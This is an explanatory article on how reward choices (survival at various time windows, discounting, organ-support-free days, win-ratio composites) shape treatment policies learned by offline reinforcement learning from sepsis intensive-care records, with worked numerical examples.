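# Reward design for reinforcement learning in critical care: mortality rewards, sparsity and proxy outcomes

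## How treatment policies are learned from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns from the results of earlier decisions which decision to take in each situation. In critical care, researchers apply it to intensive-care records, which include the measurements staff took, the drugs and fluids they gave, and whether the patient lived. The algorithm produces a treatment policy, a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment decision. The algorithm's designers must first define the reward, a number that measures how good a result is. Reward design is the problem of choosing this number well.

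In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of this kind from 2010 to 2019. Sixteen dealt with drug dosing. Later papers on dosing most often address the treatment of sepsis.

### Sepsis and the two treatments in question

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. In the current international guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. They add that many survivors have new or worse physical, cognitive and mental health problems.

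The reinforcement-learning papers mostly model decisions about the circulation, rather than about the antibiotics that treat the infection itself. Blood pressure often falls in sepsis, and doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the bloodstream, and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first-choice vasopressor. ICU Management & Practice (2026), summarising the new guidelines, gives the target as a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, and CHEST Physician reports a lower goal of 60 to 65 mmHg for older patients.

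A blood pressure target leaves many treatment decisions open. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, list questions that decades of research have not settled: how much fluid an individual patient needs, which patients need a vasopressor and when to start it, and how to balance the two. Too much fluid can improve blood pressure now but damage organs later. Practice therefore varies widely, which gives a learning algorithm the examples it needs of similar patients who received different treatments.

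Two measurements of the patient's condition recur in the rewards. One is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. This happens in sepsis because low blood pressure reduces oxygen delivery. The definition of septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, includes a lactate level above 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) despite adequate fluids, in a patient who needs vasopressors to hold blood pressure at 65 mmHg. According to *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department*, mortality in septic shock frequently exceeds 40%.

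The other measurement is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, score. Staff grade six systems (lungs, brain, circulation, liver, blood clotting and kidneys) from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) explains that it was designed to describe organ dysfunction over time, not to predict outcome, although higher scores are associated with higher mortality. Staff normally calculate it once every 24 hours, using the worst value for each system. Treatment also directly affects the score. A patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg scores 1 for circulation without drugs, but any dose of norepinephrine raises that to at least 3, even if the drug returns the pressure to normal. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025)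 presents the first update in 30 years, with new thresholds and newer forms of organ support. The reinforcement-learning studies described below predate it and use the original score.

### States, actions and values

The algorithm treats a patient's stay as a series of time steps. At each step, the **state**, s, is the patient's recorded condition, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. The **action**, a, is the treatment decision for that step. The probability of each possible next state, s′, depends on s and a. This model is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the past information relevant to what happens next. The assumption is only approximate when the records omit much of what a doctor sees at the bedside.

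After each action comes a **reward**, r, a number for how good the result was. The **return** is the sum of the rewards over the stay, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With four-hour steps, a reward that arrives a day later is six steps away, so it keeps 94% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and 53% at γ = 0.9.

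A **policy**, π, assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that makes finer distinctions between patients. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The usual tool is the **action value**, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Once the Q values of the best policy are known, that policy can be recovered by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

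Finding those values rests on a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. An algorithm can start with arbitrary guesses for Q and correct them, one recorded step at a time, by the rule that Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) give in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*:

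Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the next state, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose the current estimate for giving a moderate dose in some state is 40. A patient in that state got the dose, no reward followed at that step, and the patient moved to a state whose best action has a value of 60. With γ = 0.99, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 40 to 59.4, so it becomes 41.94. Over many passes through the records, these updates carry information about later rewards back to earlier decisions.

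The maximum in the formula allows an algorithm to improve on its examples. The update credits the first dose with the value of the best follow-up, even if the doctor in the record did something mediocre next. If the rule instead uses the value of the doctor's actual next action, it estimates how good the doctors' own policy was.

### Learning without trying anything

This method, called Q-learning, is guaranteed to find the best policy if the data cover every action in every state repeatedly. A program learning a video game can come close to meeting this condition by playing a few million games with random moves. Researchers can't give septic patients random doses of norepinephrine, so they use **offline reinforcement learning**, which means learning a policy from a fixed set of past records without trying it on patients.

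Each record shows the result of the decision that was made, but not what the alternatives would have done. If doctors almost never withhold vasopressors from patients in deep shock, the data contain almost no evidence about the effect of withholding them. The algorithm still produces a Q value for withholding, but that value is an extrapolation, and taking the maximum over actions tends to select extrapolations that are too high. Designers therefore keep the learned policy close to what doctors did, by forbidding rare actions or penalizing departures from the recorded ones.

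Offline learning also makes a finished policy hard to evaluate, because its designers cannot run it on patients and count the deaths. They instead use **off-policy evaluation**, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed the policy.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They released their code and data queries, and by March 2019 they knew of well over a dozen preprints using their sepsis dataset. The AI Clinician's design choices have therefore become something like defaults.

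The data came from MIMIC-III, an open database of anonymised admissions to the intensive-care units of a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The team used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis. For each, they took a window of up to 72 hours, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, and divided it into at most 18 four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, averaged or summed over the four hours. The team excluded patients whose treatment doctors had apparently withdrawn as futile, because decisions in those last hours are no longer meant to keep the patient alive and would have distorted what the algorithm learned.

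A clustering algorithm sorted the patient time steps into 750 groups of similar condition, and each group served as one state. To define the actions, the team divided the doses of each treatment into five levels. One level was no dose, and the other four each covered a quarter of the non-zero doses.

| Level | Intravenous fluid, mL per four hours | Highest vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min (norepinephrine equivalent) |
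|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end of the recorded series, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, and the discount factor was 0.99.

Because there were so few states and actions, the team could compute the final policy from a table of transitions instead of using step-by-step Q-learning. They counted how often each action led from each state to every other state, discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and used the resulting table as a model of how patients respond. Then they applied policy iteration, which computes the value of a policy, switches every state to its best action, and repeats until the policy stops changing.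 They repeated the whole process 500 times with different random selections of the training data and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

A four-hour time step is long for septic shock. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that the step is coarse and described it as a trade-off between the availability of data and the ability to model sudden changes. Their reply also shows how far the policy was restricted to familiar actions. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues offered this as reassurance, but it also means that in the other 237 states, nearly a third, the policy recommended an action that clinicians had chosen 5% of the time or less.

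Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the value of the treatment their system selected was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. In a second database of 79,073 admissions to other American units, off-policy evaluation gave a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to +100. Critics have since disputed this estimate. Under the policy, patients would have received less fluid and more vasopressor than they did, with vasopressors given 30% of the time instead of 17%. The other main finding was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This is an association in past records, and no patient in the study received a dose because the system recommended it. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the approach could improve outcomes and called for prospective trials. In a reply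 to critics about five months after publication, they described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

### The goal, the reward and the yardstick

In papers on learned treatment policies, a "better" policy can mean one that comes closer to what clinicians want for the patient, earns more of the reward that the algorithm maximised, or scores higher on the measure that the researchers used to judge the result. The meaning often changes within a paper without notice, which causes a lot of confusion.

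Clinicians want patients to survive and to leave hospital able to think, walk and look after themselves. No reward described so far covers all of these goals. Komorowski and colleagues defend survival at 90 days as the outcome that matters to patients. They have a point about the alternatives, since experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good" with extra fluid that does harm later. But the reward is +100 whether a survivor has severe brain damage or goes back to work. Riachi and colleagues note that a two-valued reward also leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter stay. They also warn that a designer who fully understands the clinical goal still cannot always tell whether an algorithm trained on a given reward will reach it.

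A policy can be trained on one measure of mortality and evaluated on another. The AI Clinician's training reward used survival at 90 days. The second database did not record this, so the team used in-hospital deaths to evaluate the policy there. In the MIMIC-III cohort, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days, so roughly two in five of the 90-day deaths came after discharge. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rebuilt the same dataset but switched to in-hospital mortality because they considered it more closely connected to what doctors did in the first three days.

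*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) uses different measures for its objective, its training reward and its evaluation. The study used the same database and the same 25 actions, with a neural network to estimate Q. Its stated objective was patient survival. The training reward combined changes in SOFA and lactate at every step with a final +15 if the patient survived the stay in intensive care or −15 if not. In the paper's words, SOFA "acts as a proxy for patient health". The policy was judged mainly by comparing its doses with those actually given and looking at mortality in hospital. On the paper's own definitions, a patient who left intensive care alive and died a week later on a general ward would be scored +15 at the end of training and counted as a death in the evaluation.

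### A patient to carry forward

An invented patient will make the differences between rewards concrete. She has sepsis, her records contain five readings four hours apart, and she survives.

| Reading | Hours | SOFA | Lactate, mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 2 |

Five readings give four intervals over which to score a change. SOFA rises by 1, stays level, then falls by 2 and by 1. Lactate rises by 1, then falls by 1 three times. The measures disagree only in the second interval, when lactate falls while SOFA stays at 9, so whether the treatment in those four hours looks like a success depends on which measure the designer puts into the reward.

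## Survival as the reward

A reward based only on survival, such as the AI Clinician's final +100 or −100, uses neither SOFA nor lactate. The rewards for the invented patient's four intervals are 0, 0, 0 and +100. They would have been the same if her lactate had doubled, provided she lived.

### What the reward adds up to

Let p be the probability that a patient survives under some policy. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is +100 with probability p and −100 with probability 1 − p, so the expected return is

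E[G] = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

If the reward is +100 when the patient survives and −100 when the patient dies, with no other rewards and no discounting, the expected return is 0 at a 50% chance of survival and 80 at a 90% chance. Each extra percentage point of survival adds 2, so the policy with the highest expected return is also the one with the highest chance of survival.

The choice of 100 is arbitrary. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used +50 and −50, which on their own would rank policies in the same order. The size matters only when a designer adds other rewards. Zhang and colleagues also subtract 0.3 for every point SOFA rises, so a one-point rise lowers the expected reward as much as a fall of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of survival.

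On this scale, a negative Q value for a treatment means that a patient given it will probably die, not that the treatment is the wrong choice. If the best available treatment gives a very sick patient a 30% chance of survival, its undiscounted Q is −40, but every alternative has a lower value. Finding the best treatment requires comparing the Q values of different actions in the same state.

### What discounting does to a death

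With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI Clinician's return no longer corresponds exactly to survival. Measured from the first step, a death at step 2 gives a return of −99, while a death at step 18, the last possible step, gives −100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about −84.3. A policy that cannot save a patient but keeps her alive for another 64 hours therefore increases its return by 14.7 points. Without discounting, the same increase would require a rise of about 7 percentage points in the chance of survival.

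This can change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose that under policy A half the patients survive to the end of an 18-step record and the other half die at step 2. The expected return is 0.5 × 84.3 − 0.5 × 99, or −7.4. Under policy B only 46% survive, but every death comes at step 18. The expected return is 0.46 × 84.3 − 0.54 × 84.3, or −6.7. The algorithm selects policy B because its expected return is higher, although four more patients in every hundred die.

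The example is extreme because few treatments delay every death by almost three days. The distortion is much smaller in patients likely to live. If 90% survive under policy A, the same delay makes up for less than one percentage point of survival. The distortion is largest among patients who are probably dying, and for them 64 more hours of intensive care may be a burden rather than a benefit.

Discounting has the opposite effect for survivors. The algorithm receives a reward of 99 for a survivor whose record ends at step 2 and 84.3 for one whose record ends at step 18, so it favours treatments after which survivors leave intensive care quickly.

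Zhang and colleagues justify their discount factor of 0.99 by saying that it gives late deaths nearly the same importance as early ones. Whether it does depends on the length of a step. They divided 72 hours into 36 two-hour steps, so a death at the last step has only 70% of the weight of a death at the first. With four-hour steps the figure would be 84%, and with hourly steps 49%. A designer who halves the step length has to take the square root of the discount factor (0.995 instead of 0.99) to keep the same discount per hour.

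The AI Clinician's final reward depends on survival at 90 days but arrives at the end of the recorded series, which is at most 72 hours long. A patient with a full record who dies on day 4 and another who dies on day 89 both get −84.3 after discounting. The discount depends on the length of the record, so it doesn't reflect how long a patient lives after the record ends.

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 1. Every stay ends, so the sum of rewards is still finite. To keep a lower discount factor, a designer can instead score survival as +100 and death as 0. Postponing a certain death then earns nothing, although a quick recovery still earns more than a slow one.

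Discounting also affects how to read the AI Clinician's published values. In the second database, the estimated value of the doctors' treatment was 56.9. Under the undiscounted formula, this corresponds to 78% survival, but 83.6% of those patients left hospital alive, which corresponds to a value of 67.2. Komorowski and colleagues report that records in their data had 14.4 steps on average. If records in the second database were about as long, the final reward kept roughly 87% of its weight, which would reduce 67.2 to about 59, so discounting probably explains most of the discrepancy.

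### When to count the death

"Survived" needs a cut-off, and the choice changes the labels of many patients.

| Patients | Died in intensive care | Died in hospital | Died within 28 days | Died within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, AI Clinician's training database | 7.4% | 11.3% | not given | 18.9% |
| Sepsis, AI Clinician's second database | 9.8% | 16.4% | not given | not recorded |
| Brain injury, Zhang and colleagues' training set | not given | 12.9% | 16.5% | not given |

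In the AI Clinician's training data, about three in five of the patients who died within 90 days were alive when they left intensive care. A reward based on survival to intensive care discharge gives all of them +100. The gap is smaller but still substantial in the brain-injury data, where 284 patients died in hospital and 362 died within 28 days, so at least 78 of the 28-day deaths happened outside the hospital.

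Clinical trials also differ in how long they count deaths. *Designing phase 3 sepsis trials* (Mebazaa, Laterre and colleagues, 2016) lists seven large trials. Two counted deaths up to day 28, three counted deaths up to day 90, and two counted in-hospital deaths up to day 60.

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue for a short window, on the grounds that designers should hold an algorithm responsible only for outcomes within its scope. They warn that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. The ±100 baseline reward they compare with their own method therefore uses death before discharge from intensive care. Luo and colleagues switched to in-hospital mortality for a similar reason, on clinical advice.

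Unrelated deaths after discharge are a weaker reason to use a short window than they seem. Suppose 80% of patients given treatment X leave hospital alive, compared with 75% of those given treatment Y, and one in ten of those discharged then dies at home for unrelated reasons. Survival at 90 days is 72% for X and 67.5% for Y, so X is still better. Unrelated deaths change the order only by chance, or if the patients who got X were frailer in ways that the records missed. They do make the difference harder to detect, because it shrinks while the outcome becomes more variable. In this example, a study would need about 50% more patients. But if the later deaths do depend on the treatment, a short window misses an effect that a designer would want to know about. The worry about discharge also fits these systems poorly, since the sepsis policy of Xu and colleagues chooses among 25 combinations of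 doses and can't discharge anyone.

Komorowski and colleagues support their 90-day window by citing trials of blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation as evidence that better short-term measurements can come with worse survival. The blood pressure evidence is weaker than this suggests. SEPSISPAM, one of the trials they cite, randomised 776 patients with septic shock to a high or a low blood pressure target. By day 28, 36.6% of the high-target group and 34% of the low-target group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial gives a good reason not to reward higher blood pressure for its own sake, but it isn't evidence that a treatment can reduce deaths in hospital and cause them afterwards, which would be the direct argument for waiting 90 days.

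Mebazaa and colleagues argue that early mortality is a good outcome measure only if early survival predicts longer survival with an acceptable quality of life. In their view, sepsis meets this condition poorly because survivors often have lasting damage to muscles, nerves, heart and kidneys.

Another weakness of windows that end at discharge is that their length depends on when staff send patients home or elsewhere. A hospital that moves dying patients to a hospice lowers its in-hospital mortality without saving anyone. A policy that chose when to discharge patients could exploit this. A dosing policy can't do so directly, but it can still learn from wrong labels, because a patient who dies after being transferred counts as a success for whatever doses she received. One of the seven sepsis trials, which tested a statin, reduced this problem by counting deaths until the patient was discharged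 home, so a transfer to another institution did not end the count.

A fixed window avoids the problem if the records include deaths outside the hospital. Neither 28 nor 90 days is clearly right, because a longer window captures more delayed harm but also more unrelated deaths. One study of sedation uses 30 days. Some designers avoid a single cut-off by making the penalty depend on when the patient died.

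### Why survival seems the right goal

The argument for rewarding survival has four main premises:

1. Survival matters to patients more than any other result of treatment for sepsis.
2. Researchers can record death without exercising judgement.
3. A count of deaths combines a treatment's benefits and harms.
4. Fluids and vasopressors affect who survives.

Nearly everyone agrees that death matters, and it is also unusually easy to record. *Outcome measures in clinical trials of treatments for acute severe haemorrhage* makes this case for trials in patients with severe bleeding, and calls death from any cause unequivocal because nobody has to decide what the patient died of. For trials in which staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of tissue-perfusion-guided resuscitation in shock* rates mortality as mostly at low risk of bias, but treats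 length of stay and organ support as subjective outcomes. A doctor who believes in a treatment may take the patient off a ventilator sooner, but can't record a dead patient as alive.

Mebazaa and colleagues write that all-cause mortality is robust because it reflects the net benefit of an intervention. If a vasopressor rescues some patients from shock and kills others by disturbing the heart's rhythm, the number of deaths reflects both effects, whereas a reward based on blood pressure would reflect only the benefit.

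The premise that treatment affects survival is the most doubtful of the four. None of the seven trials in the list improved short-term survival, and several tested fluids, blood pressure targets or protocols for resuscitation. Mebazaa and colleagues suggest that a drug or protocol aimed at one part of an illness as varied as sepsis may be unable to change all-cause mortality. However, they also observe that sepsis mortality had fallen from about 40% to about 20% in a decade, and they think better general care may explain the fall.

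*Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock* (Nagy, Hollósi and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It pooled randomised trials in which doctors guided fluid treatment by testing how each patient responded to fluid, which is close to what a learned policy is supposed to do. Across eight trials with 901 patients, personalised fluid reduced the odds of death by day 30 by 38% (95% confidence interval 7% to 58%). The result is fragile, since leaving out any one of three small trials removes its statistical significance, and Nagy and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate to low.

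These trials are a useful check on the AI Clinician's estimates. The 27.6-point difference between its policy and the doctors' equals almost 14 percentage points of survival, even before correcting for discounting. Policies tailored to each patient may do better than the uniform protocols used in most trials, but an estimate this large needs much stronger evidence than past records can provide.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that nothing a survival reward leaves out should change how two treatments are ranked. The main objections are to this premise.

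### What a survival reward leaves out

The reward is +100 for every survivor, whatever their condition, and −100 for every death. Suppose that 80% of patients survive under policy A and 79% under policy B, but that half of the survivors under A cannot live independently, compared with 10% under B. Without discounting, policy A has a value of 60 and policy B a value of 58, even though about 71 in every 100 patients are alive and independent under B and only 40 under A. The reward does not depend on what patients prefer. Some would still choose policy A, but Mebazaa and colleagues point out that many people with sepsis are old and have other life-limiting illnesses, and that survival may matter less to them than independence and quality of life.

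A survival reward also doesn't account for what the patient goes through. If the patient lives, the undiscounted return is the same after two days on a ventilator as after twenty. Riachi and colleagues add that a two-valued reward can't express the cost of treatment. Xu and colleagues warn of a "Pyrrhic victory", in which an algorithm achieves survival through aggressive intervention.

Counting only some deaths would not answer these objections, but it might answer another, that many patients die of things no dose of norepinephrine could have prevented. The haemorrhage paper reports that between 30% and 65% of deaths in patients with severe bleeding have other causes, and a designer might want to exclude such deaths from the reward. This is hard to do in sepsis because, as Mebazaa and colleagues note, several organs often fail together and doctors can't tell which failure was the primary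 cause. All-cause mortality is attractive because it avoids judging the cause of death, and a designer who counted only "sepsis deaths" would have to make that judgement.

### Deaths after doctors withdraw life support

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop life support, as Mebazaa and colleagues note. Doctors and families usually make this decision because they expect the patient to die or to survive in a state she would not have wanted. *Paradigm shifts in critical care medicine* notes more broadly that mortality is not always a clean binary outcome, because frailty, earlier illness and the patient's preferences all affect it. Two patients with identical measurements and treatment can have different outcomes because one had refused prolonged ventilation. The reward is −100 for her and perhaps +100 for the other, and the algorithm has to attribute the difference to their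 doses or to chance.

The −100 penalty for death is also ethically problematic because it scores a death that respected the patient's wishes as the worst possible result. With discounting, a policy earns extra reward for delaying that death.

Records rarely state that staff withdrew treatment, so the AI Clinician's designers inferred it. They excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer getting them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that time. This rule misses patients who never had vasopressors and died after staff removed a ventilator. It also wrongly excludes patients who came off vasopressors because they were improving but then died suddenly of something else.

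A more serious problem is that the rule removes only patients who died and had received vasopressors. If 50 of 100 patients on high doses die, 20 of them after doctors withdraw treatment, removing those 20 leaves 30 deaths among 80 patients. Mortality then appears to be 37.5% instead of 50%, which makes high doses look safer than they were. The AI Clinician's policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so this error favors its recommendations, though the size of the error depends on how many deaths the rule removed.

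If patients whose treatment was withdrawn are kept in the data, the records will show staff stopping vasopressors in the sickest patients shortly before death, and an algorithm could infer that stopping the drugs caused the deaths. A possible compromise is to keep each record up to the decision to withdraw treatment and discard the steps after it. The algorithm can then still attribute part of the patient's decline to earlier treatment, but it no longer treats the last hours as an attempt to save the patient. This requires a reliable time for the decision, which a rule based on doses can only estimate.

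### Days free of organ support

To measure more than survival, trials often count **organ-support-free days**. These are usually the days, in a fixed period after enrolment, on which the patient is alive without a ventilator, dialysis or vasopressors. This definition doesn't specify how to score patients who die or who come off support and then need it again.

*Esmolol infusion in patients with septic shock and tachycardia*, a small feasibility study of a drug that slows the heart, uses a "last off" rule, counting only the days after all support is removed for the last time in a 28-day period. It scores death as −1 so that death is not equated with prolonged organ failure. *Therapeutic-dose heparin combined with antiplatelets in noncritically ill patients with COVID-19* also scores death as −1, over 21 days, and gives 22 to patients who never needed support. The protocol in *Treatment of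 Middle East Respiratory Syndrome* similarly counts days outside intensive care, but scores death as 0. *Heterogeneous treatment effects of dexamethasone 12 mg versus 6 mg* counts the days each patient spent alive without support, even if the patient later died.

Four invented patients show how much this matters over 28 days.

| Patient | "Last off" rule, death = −1 | All free days, death = 0 | All free days, no penalty for death |
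|---|---|---|---|
| On support days 1–5, survives | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| On support days 1–5 and 11–12, survives | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| On support all 28 days, survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On support days 1–3, dies on day 20 | −1 | 0 | 16 |

With no penalty for death, the patient who died scores far higher than one who lived through 28 days of support. If death scores 0, they tie. Scoring death as −1 ranks the patient who died below the survivor, which is enough for a trial that uses the score only to rank patients. The heparin study similarly sorts its patients into three ordered groups: no organ support, organ support, and death.

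A reinforcement-learning algorithm averages the scores, and −1 is a poor choice for this because it makes death only one day worse than four weeks on a ventilator. Suppose 80% of patients survive under one policy, with 20 free days each, for an average score of 15.8. Under another policy, 75% survive, with 22 free days each, for an average of 16.25. The algorithm chooses the second policy, although five more patients in every hundred die. A designer can prevent this by making the penalty for death much larger, but then has to decide how many days of organ support a life is worth, a decision the trial score did not require.

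This outcome has a further problem as a reward for a vasopressor policy, because vasopressors are one of the forms of support it counts. Withholding norepinephrine adds a free day by definition, even if the patient still needs it. Only a large enough penalty for death, or a later need for other support, discourages the algorithm from withholding it too soon. Raw duration of support would be a worse reward, since a patient who dies on day 2 has needed only two days of it. Nagy and colleagues caution against comparing durations between patients who died early and survivors who had long treatment.

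### Putting death first

Some trials combine death with other outcomes in a single yes-or-no result. In *Persistent organ dysfunction plus death*, Heyland, Muscedere and colleagues (2011) proposed recording a bad outcome if a patient died or still needed vasopressors, dialysis or a ventilator later in the illness. They wanted to make smaller trials possible, since more patients reach the combined outcome than die. But the number of bad outcomes stays the same if a treatment kills a patient who would otherwise have still needed dialysis.

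A **hierarchical composite** ranks outcomes by importance. Analysts pair every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group. If one patient in a pair lived and the other died, the survivor's group gets a win. If both lived, the analysts compare the next outcome, such as days on organ support, and if that is equal, the one after it, such as length of stay. The **win ratio** is the treatment group's wins divided by its losses, and a ratio above 1 favours the treatment.

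If 25 patients die in each of two groups of 100, one treated and one control, comparing every treated patient with every control gives 10,000 pairs. The treatment wins 1,875 pairs because the treated patient lived and the control died, and loses 1,875 for the opposite reason. Both patients die in 625 pairs, which count here as ties. Both live in the remaining 5,625, and the patient with the shorter organ support wins. If that is the treated patient in 55% of those pairs, the treatment has 4,969 wins and 4,406 losses in total, so the composite favours it with a win ratio of 1.13 even though mortality is the same in both groups.

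Nagy and colleagues report that ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a 2025 trial of resuscitation in septic shock, found a benefit on its composite outcome without a significant effect on mortality. Less time on organ support is a real benefit to patients, but a reader who sees only the win ratio cannot tell whether patients spent less time on support or fewer of them died. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of each win, because coming off a ventilator one day earlier counts as much as surviving.

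The win ratio doesn't translate directly into a reward, since a win compares two patients and a reward scores only one. A designer can imitate its order of outcomes by giving survival 1,000 points and each organ-support-free day 1 point, so that any survivor scores more than any patient who died. Across many patients, extra free days can still offset lower survival, but at a small, explicit rate. One extra free day per patient is worth as much as a tenth of a percentage point of survival.

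None of these alternatives accounts for disability. A patient who leaves hospital with severe brain damage after three days on a ventilator scores 25 organ-support-free days out of 28, which is higher than the score of a patient who needed a week of ventilation and went back to work. Including disability in the reward would require records of how patients lived after discharge.

Combining outcomes into a single score loses information. Mebazaa and colleagues describe how some recent trials in acute heart failure have dealt with this by using a composite to judge whether the treatment works and reporting all-cause mortality separately as a safety check. Designers of learned policies can do the same by training on a richer reward and reporting estimated survival separately.

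## Why one delayed outcome per patient teaches little

Whether a designer scores survival, organ-support-free days or a mixture of outcomes at the end of a stay, each patient yields only one number. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls a reward for survival alone a widely used baseline and criticises it for giving no feedback during the stay.

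With one outcome per patient, the reward is **sparse**, meaning that it is zero at almost every step, so the algorithm has few outcomes to learn from. The reward is also delayed until after many decisions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them caused the outcome, a problem known as **credit assignment**. Separately, doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so deaths among heavily treated patients partly reflect how sick they already were. This distortion is called **confounding by indication**.

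More patients would ease sparsity, and a good model of how a patient's condition changes from step to step would help with delay, but neither would remove confounding. Even if patients received only one treatment each and died or recovered within the hour, a treatment that doctors reserved for the sickest could still have the highest death rate. To remove confounding, researchers have to randomise treatment or record whatever led doctors to choose it.

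### How many patients a comparison of deaths needs

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) uses hourly records of 18,472 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died in intensive care. Deaths make up only 0.07% of the roughly 2.6 million hourly states.

A standard calculation from clinical trials shows how little a few thousand deaths can settle. Suppose that 20% of patients die without a treatment and 18% die with it. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of patients they need in each group is

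n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.18, n is about 6,000, or 12,000 patients in all. If the treatment lowered mortality by one percentage point instead of two, each group would need about 25,000 patients. These figures are for a single yes-or-no choice in a randomised trial.

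The AI Clinician had 17,083 admissions, enough for one such comparison. But it had to estimate values for 25 actions in each of 750 states, or 18,750 values. At an average of 14.4 steps per record, the data contain roughly 246,000 steps, or about 330 per state and 13 per value. If doctors had split the 330 steps in one state evenly between two treatments, a comparison of deaths could reliably detect a fall in mortality from 20% to about 9%, but not a much smaller one. This is optimistic, because some of those steps come from the same patient and doctors rarely split their choices evenly.

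Delay increases the number of patients needed because the outcome reflects many decisions, each with a smaller effect. If ten successive decisions contribute equally to lowering mortality by two percentage points, each lowers it by 0.2 points. Researchers would need more than 600,000 patients in each group to detect that effect by directly comparing deaths.

Reinforcement learning can do better than this because the Bellman update values earlier decisions using estimates for later states, instead of comparing patient deaths separately for each decision.

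### How a final reward spreads backwards

For example, the invented patient's four intervals have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and +100. Suppose all Q values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the algorithm goes through her record repeatedly from beginning to end.

| Pass through the record | Q, decision 1 | Q, decision 2 | Q, decision 3 | Q, decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
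| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.77 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 5.18 | 34.4 |

On the first pass, only the last decision has a reward, so its estimate moves a tenth of the way from 0 to 100, reaching 10. On the second pass, the update for decision 3 uses that estimate, raising decision 3's own estimate to 0.1 × 0.99 × 10 = 0.99. The first decision gets no credit until the fourth pass, and in an 18-step record it would get none until the eighteenth. If the algorithm kept training on only this record, the four estimates would approach 97.0, 98.0, 99 and 100.

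The slowness is easy to fix. An algorithm that works backward through each record carries some credit to every decision in one pass. The AI Clinician avoided the problem by computing its values from a table of transitions. Estimation error is harder to fix, because the update for one step uses the estimates for the next step as if they were correct.

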